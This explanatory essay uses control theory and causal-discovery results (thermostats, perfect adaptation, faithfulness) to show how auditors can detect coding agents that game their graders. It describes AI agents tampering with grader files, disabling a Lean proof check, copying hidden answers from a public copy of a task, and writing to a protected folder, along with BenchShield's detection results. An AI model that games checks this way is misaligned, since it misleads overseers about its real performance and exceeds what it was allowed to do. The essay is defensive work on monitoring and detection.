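A lit candle beside a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because it warms the air around the sensor and the thermostat turns down the furnace. The thermostat has no mechanism that detects candles. It senses only its own temperature, so it can't distinguish a candle from a crowd of people or a warm day. Kennaway points out that someone who noticed the furnace running less whenever a candle burned might look for such a mechanism.

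Investigators can use the same effect to find control systems. Kennaway takes the procedure, the Test for the Controlled Variable, from William Powers. The investigator picks a variable that some system may be holding steady and applies a disturbance that should move it. If the variable moves about as far as expected, nothing is controlling it. If it moves much less, something is probably counteracting the disturbance, and the investigator then tries to find out what.

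In this test a missing effect is evidence of control, because the investigator already knows that the disturbance can affect the signal, and roughly how strongly. The auditor with the thermostat's log lacked that knowledge and took a missing correlation as evidence that the heater had no influence. The statistics are also sounder here, because the conclusion doesn't rest on a test's failure to detect something. If an open window should cool a room by 3 degrees, and the measured change is 0.1 degrees with a margin of error of 0.3, the data are inconsistent with the prediction.

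Suppose an auditor gives harder tasks to the coding agent that tampers after failures, and the share it really solves falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Tampering still works 95 per cent of the time, so the pass rate falls only from 98 to 96.5 per cent. If comparable agents' pass rates fall by 30 percentage points on the same tasks, a fall of only 1.5 points is suspicious.

The disturbance must be one the system can handle. If a heater can add at most 20 degrees, a cold spell that requires 30 will cool the room, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that nothing controls the temperature. A disturbance that changes too quickly for the system to counter can cause the same mistake. The table shows what happens in Kennaway's simulated loop, with a gain of 100, when the disturbance rises and falls regularly.

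| Time for one rise and fall | Share of the disturbance's swing that reaches the signal | Correlation of output and disturbance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 0.6% | −1.00 |
| 1 second | 6% | −1.00 |
| 0.1 seconds | 53% | −0.85 |
| 0.01 seconds | 99% | −0.16 |

An investigator who used only the fastest disturbance would find that the signal moved almost exactly as expected without control.

The main rival explanation for a steady signal is that the disturbance never reached it. The candle may be too far from the sensor, or the tasks meant to be harder may not be hard for this agent. Something passive can also hold a signal steady. Kennaway's example is a nail, which holds an object in place but doesn't control anything.

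One way to rule these out is to check the route partway along, for instance with a second thermometer between the candle and the sensor. Another is to apply the disturbance suddenly. A controller needs time to respond, so the signal will jump before it returns. With a nail, or with no route at all, the signal won't move. For coding agents, ImpossibleBench's unsolvable tasks avoid the problem, because an agent that didn't cheat would score zero.

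Forcing the signal itself to a chosen value is less useful. Kennaway explains that the investigator either overpowers the controller, and so sees it in a state it would never normally be in, or fails and only adds another disturbance.

Kennaway also warns that the variable an investigator measures may only be close to the one the system controls. A thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, but the rest of the room can be at a different temperature if something like a candle interferes. Similarly, an agent can hold its recorded score steady while the quality of its work falls.

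### Looking for an action that tracks the disturbance

If a signal stays steady under a disturbance, something else should be changing to oppose the disturbance. In the example with harder tasks, the score barely changes, but the share of runs with tampering rises from 40 to 70 per cent. An auditor whose log includes changes to the grader's files would easily see this rise.

An auditor can detect tracking even when most of the disturbance is unmeasured. In Kennaway's simulation with a partly measured disturbance, the output's correlation with the measured 90 per cent was −0.95. Under tight control, the correlation is about minus the square root of the share measured, so it would be −0.32 if the auditor could measure only 10 per cent. Detecting a correlation of that size takes about 80 independent observations.

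An action can track a disturbance without affecting the signal. A gas meter follows cold weather as closely as the heater does, but it doesn't heat the house. Kennaway therefore treats a variable that opposes the disturbance as a candidate for the controller's output, which needs further investigation. The evidence that an action affects the signal is strong when an auditor also knows how it could do so, as when the action edits the grader.

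### Taking readings before the agent has corrected

A system that cancels a disturbance usually takes some time to do it. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies perfect adaptation, an extreme form of recovery in which a variable responds temporarily to a lasting change in an outside input, then returns to its original value as the system settles.

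One of their examples is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. If someone makes the drain smaller, less water flows out at first. The water level rises, which increases the pressure at the drain, until the outflow again equals the inflow. Once the bath has settled, the outflow is independent of the drain's size. (Nobody designed the bath to do this, so perfect adaptation is not by itself a sign of a goal.)

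The simplest check is to change the input and record whether the variable moves and then returns. The readings have to come before the system recovers, which in Kennaway's loop means within a few hundredths of a second.

For cases where nobody can take such readings, Blom and Mooij prove a test that uses only data from the settled system. The investigator alters the mechanism that directly drives some variable X, such as the drain for the outflow, and lets the system settle again. The system is capable of perfect adaptation if either of these holds:

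- X has the same distribution as before.
- The alteration has changed a variable that is not downstream of X in the graph of the settled system's independences.

The bathtub meets the first condition, and a model of a viral infection meets the second. In that model, changing how fast the immune response fades changes the number of infected cells, even though the equilibrium graph has no path from the immune response to those cells.

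The investigator must know which mechanism the alteration targets, and the alteration must affect everything it can affect in the settled system. To use the second condition, the investigator must also learn the settled system's equilibrium graph from data. Blom and Mooij do this by assuming that the data are faithful to that graph, so their test still depends on faithfulness, but to a graph that may differ from the graph of the underlying mechanisms.

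They applied these ideas to a well-known data set on protein signalling, which records the levels of active proteins in single cells. In textbook accounts, the protein RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK. Yet in the two experimental conditions they compared, MEK and ERK levels were unrelated (p = 0.35). One condition included a drug that inhibits MEK's activity, and it clearly lowered ERK. An analyst who relied on the independence would have deleted the arrow from MEK to ERK, which the experiment supports.

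The drug also raised the levels of RAF and MEK. A simple chain from RAF to MEK to ERK can't explain this, because inhibiting MEK should then affect only ERK. Blom and Mooij's model adds feedback from ERK to the start of the chain, so that RAF and MEK adapt perfectly to outside stimulation. This model predicts all three of the drug's effects.

Perfect adaptation doesn't explain the missing relation between MEK and ERK, however, because Blom and Mooij's model predicts that the two are dependent. They suggest that too much time may have passed between stimulating the cells and measuring them. They don't claim that the model is realistic, and they note that a model with so many parameters can easily fit the data. The firmest result is that an experiment revealed an influence that an independence test had missed.

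The model shows how adaptation could cause errors in causal discovery software. Given simulated data from both conditions, a simple discovery algorithm returns MEK as a cause of RAF, although in the model RAF causes MEK. In the real data, Blom and Mooij did not find the full pattern that would produce this error.

Fast readings are not enough if the auditor still compares values at the same instant. Denver Dash recommended disturbing a system and measuring it before it reaches equilibrium. Kennaway replies that the capacitor and the controller too slow to counter its disturbances show no correlation between cause and effect, even though they are not in equilibrium.

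Fast readings also show the order of events. In Kennaway's loop, the change in the output from one reading to the next is proportional to the signal, so the controller's response to the signal is obvious. The output's effect on the signal is harder to establish, because the same readings could come from a system where the output does nothing and the disturbance alone produces the signal. The disturbance would then have to keep reversing itself, as if every cold spell ended within moments of starting. To dismiss this possibility, an analyst has to know something about how the disturbances behave, such as how long cold spells usually last.

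A disturbance that starts suddenly and then stays constant is the most informative kind, because the signal jumps and then returns as the agent's output changes to cancel the disturbance, and nothing else is changing at the time.

### Testing faithfulness from the data

Faithfulness relates the data to an unknown graph, but Zhang and Spirtes observe that it has a testable consequence, which is that the data are faithful to some graph. If the Markov condition holds and the independences match no graph without loops, an analyst can detect that faithfulness has failed. The failure is undetectable if the data are unfaithful to the true graph but faithful to a false one.

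Cancellation in the two-route model is undetectable. The only independence in the data is between X and Y, and the false graph that the PC algorithm infers, X → M ← Y, implies exactly that one. With the earlier coefficients, the false graph can also reproduce the numbers, using

M = 0.5X + 0.49Y + noise

where the noise has a variance of 0.61, and X and Y are unrelated with variances of 1 and 1.64. Every variance and correlation agrees with the true model to rounding. If the variables follow normal distributions, the two models generate identical data, so no test of any kind can distinguish them by passive observation.

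Zhang and Spirtes separate out two parts of faithfulness to find out which failures are detectable. Adjacency faithfulness requires any two variables joined by an arrow to be dependent, whatever else the analyst holds fixed. Orientation faithfulness applies to three variables X, Y and Z when arrows join Y to both X and Z but no arrow joins X and Z. If both arrows point into Y, then X and Z must be dependent whenever Y is held fixed. Otherwise, X and Z must be dependent whenever Y is not held fixed.

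They prove that if the Markov condition and adjacency faithfulness hold, every failure of orientation faithfulness is detectable. In their example, taken from McDermott, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist presses the detonator with the left. The bite affects which hand presses the detonator, and pressing it causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb explodes. The bite and the explosion are therefore independent, both overall and among cases where the same hand is used. A chain or fork implies only the second independence and a collider only the first, so no graph with these adjacencies implies both.

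The standard PC algorithm would stop at the first independence and draw the arrows wrongly. Conservative PC, a modified version, checks further sets of variables and marks the triple as ambiguous if the results conflict. In simulations by Ramsey and colleagues, it was more accurate than PC on samples of moderate size even when faithfulness held, because it also marks triples as ambiguous when a dependence is too weak to determine the direction of the arrows.

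Measuring more variables can also make a cancellation detectable. If the data on birth control pills include the clotting chemical as well as pregnancy, each of the pill's effects on thrombosis runs through a measured variable. Pill and thrombosis are then independent both overall and when those two variables are held fixed, a combination that no graph implies. An auditor who suspects two cancelling routes should therefore try to measure an intermediate variable on each.

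Triangle faithfulness applies the same rule as orientation faithfulness to three variables that are all joined to one another. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, under the Markov condition and minimality, every undetectable failure of faithfulness violates triangle faithfulness. Undetectable failures therefore require a triangle and some kind of cancellation within it, and an optimizer can produce that cancellation.

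Exclusive-or patterns can occur without a triangle. In another of their examples, two people toss fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they don't. The bell is independent of each coin separately but not of both together, and no graph fits this pattern. The inverted chess game has the same structure, so an auditor who recorded the coin could detect that faithfulness had failed.

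Detecting a failure of faithfulness doesn't identify the true graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) considers triples in which every pair is independent but the three together are not. Any of the three could be the common effect of the other two. In the chess game, the common effect must be the reward function, because it is fixed after the agent acts and the coin lands.

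Near-failures of faithfulness also cause trouble, because tests of faithfulness are made up of independence tests, which have limited power. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) strengthens triangle faithfulness so that one sample size can keep errors rare across all the models the stronger assumption allows. An agent is likely to violate that assumption if its training pushes two effects ever closer to cancelling.

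*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) can assume a condition weaker than triangle faithfulness because it limits only false claims of a causal relation. If each variable has at most three neighbours and the tests use a 1 per cent level, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 4 per cent, plus the chance that an earlier step of the method fails. This suits a scientist who is worried about announcing an effect that isn't there, but it doesn't limit the chance that an auditor misses a real influence.

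### Why the two thermostats give different answers

Zhang and Spirtes classify their thermostat as a detectable failure, whereas Kennaway, who analyses different graphs, concludes that failures in control systems are undetectable.

In Zhang and Spirtes's graph, which is split by time, the furnace now is unexpectedly independent of the temperature much later, but the links in between can still be detected. No graph implies this pattern. Zhang and Spirtes also show that the PC algorithm still finds every link in a similar chain of four variables, so a failure of this kind can be harmless.

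Kennaway's graph has no time steps. Signal, error and output form a loop, and the unexpected independences are between values at the same instant. Kennaway tries out triangle faithfulness on the loop, although Zhang and Spirtes defined it only for graphs without loops. When the reference varies, six of the twelve correlations that triangle faithfulness requires to be nonzero are zero.

Such a failure can escape detection because the independences in the log fit a wrong causal graph. If the log contains only output and signal, their independence fits a graph with no arrows. If it also contains the disturbance, and the run is long enough to reveal the faint relation between disturbance and signal, the data fit a graph in which the heating (the output) and the indoor temperature (the signal) jointly determine the weather (the disturbance). We can reject that graph by common sense, but not from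 the independences alone.

Separating the moments does not fully support Zhang and Spirtes's argument, because their thermostat never responds to the temperature. If it did, the variables would form triangles, since the temperature would affect the heater and both would affect the temperature at the next step. In the earlier example from control engineering, the next reading is 0.9 times the present one plus 0.5 times the action, plus noise. The controller that keeps the signal steadiest sets the action to −1.8 times the reading. The reading's direct effect on the next reading then cancels its effect through the action (0.9 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0), so successive readings are independent and triangle faithfulness fails.

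If the action also varies slightly at random, these three variables fit a false graph in which the present reading and the next one both cause the action. Here the order of events in the log rules out that graph, because a later reading can't cause an earlier action. Given the correct order, assuming minimality is enough to recover all three arrows.

*Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (Mogensen, 2023) reaches a general version of this conclusion for processes that unfold in time. The method draws an arrow from one process to another if the first one's past helps predict the second one's immediate future, given the past of everything else. The analyst can then learn the graph by assuming minimality instead of faithfulness.

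This is the best argument for frequent, time-stamped logs, but controllers can violate its conditions. Mogensen assumes that the log covers every relevant process, and an unrecorded, lasting disturbance would be a hidden common cause. The action must also contain information that the signal's history doesn't. An integral controller without noise computes its output from the signal's past errors, so the output adds nothing to a prediction made from the signal's full history. Zhang and Spirtes similarly warn that minimality is doubtful when one variable exactly determines another.

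### A second measurement and a record of how the score arose

The candle leaves the thermostat's reading steady, but a thermometer across the room shows the drop in temperature. An auditor can check a coding agent in the same way by copying its finished code to a clean machine after each run and scoring it there with the original tests. This doesn't change the agent's behaviour as long as the agent doesn't know about the second score and isn't trained on it.

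For the agent that tampers after failures, the second pass rate would be 60 per cent instead of 98, and the full difference between its two methods would reappear. Regrading a modest number of runs can also catch rare tampering. If 2 per cent of runs are false passes, checking about 150 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Regrading does not catch every hack. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent added a setting to its submission that turned off the essential check. The grader ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it still awarded full marks because the setting was part of the submission. Another agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task online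 and submitted them in the required format. An honest run of the same task also got full marks, and no grader that checks only the finished file could reliably tell the two runs apart.

The remedy in such cases is to record how the score was produced. BenchShield, software that runs within the evaluation system, logs what the agent could see and change, what reached the grader, and where the reported score came from. It checks these events against fixed rules, and language models review questions of meaning, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers. A monitor with only tasks, answers and passes lacks this kind of outside knowledge.

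Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's run, and found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69 per cent. Three annotators reviewed every trajectory independently. The trajectories came from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. The 69 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents hack, because the sample kept only runs with complete files and included hacks that someone had deliberately elicited. One benchmark had 23,648 runs and contributed 55 trajectories, 48 of them with hacking.

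The benchmarks' ordinary records almost never established whether an attempted hack had affected the score. Without that information, it is hard to tell successful hacks from failed ones, and many attempts achieve nothing. For example, one agent used an unprotected control service to place its answer in a folder it had no permission to write to. A later check rejected the file, and the agent scored zero.

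The timing fits the earlier description of agents that hack after honest work stalls. The median first attempt to hack came 60 per cent of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. Zheng and colleagues did not determine whether failure had triggered the attempts.

In a test on 144 cases, BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 and was right in 96 per cent of those. It certified none of the 60 deliberate exploits as clean, though it gave no verdict on eight and failed to detect the agent's part in two. A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the final score was right 36 per cent of the time on 40 trajectories, worse than a coin toss. The two figures come from different samples, and many of BenchShield's cases were replays of known exploits or runs of reference solutions, so the gap in ordinary use could be smaller. Even so, a transcript is clearly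 a poor substitute for a record of what reached the grader.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated the effect of a simpler precaution, running the grader in a separate environment. This would have removed the vulnerability from 82 to 95 per cent of the affected tasks in each of four categories: seeing hidden material, altering the grader's files, passing it undeclared input, and forging the source of the score. It would have fixed none of the tasks where the grader counted a crash as a pass, or where its tests accepted work that didn't meet the task's real aim.
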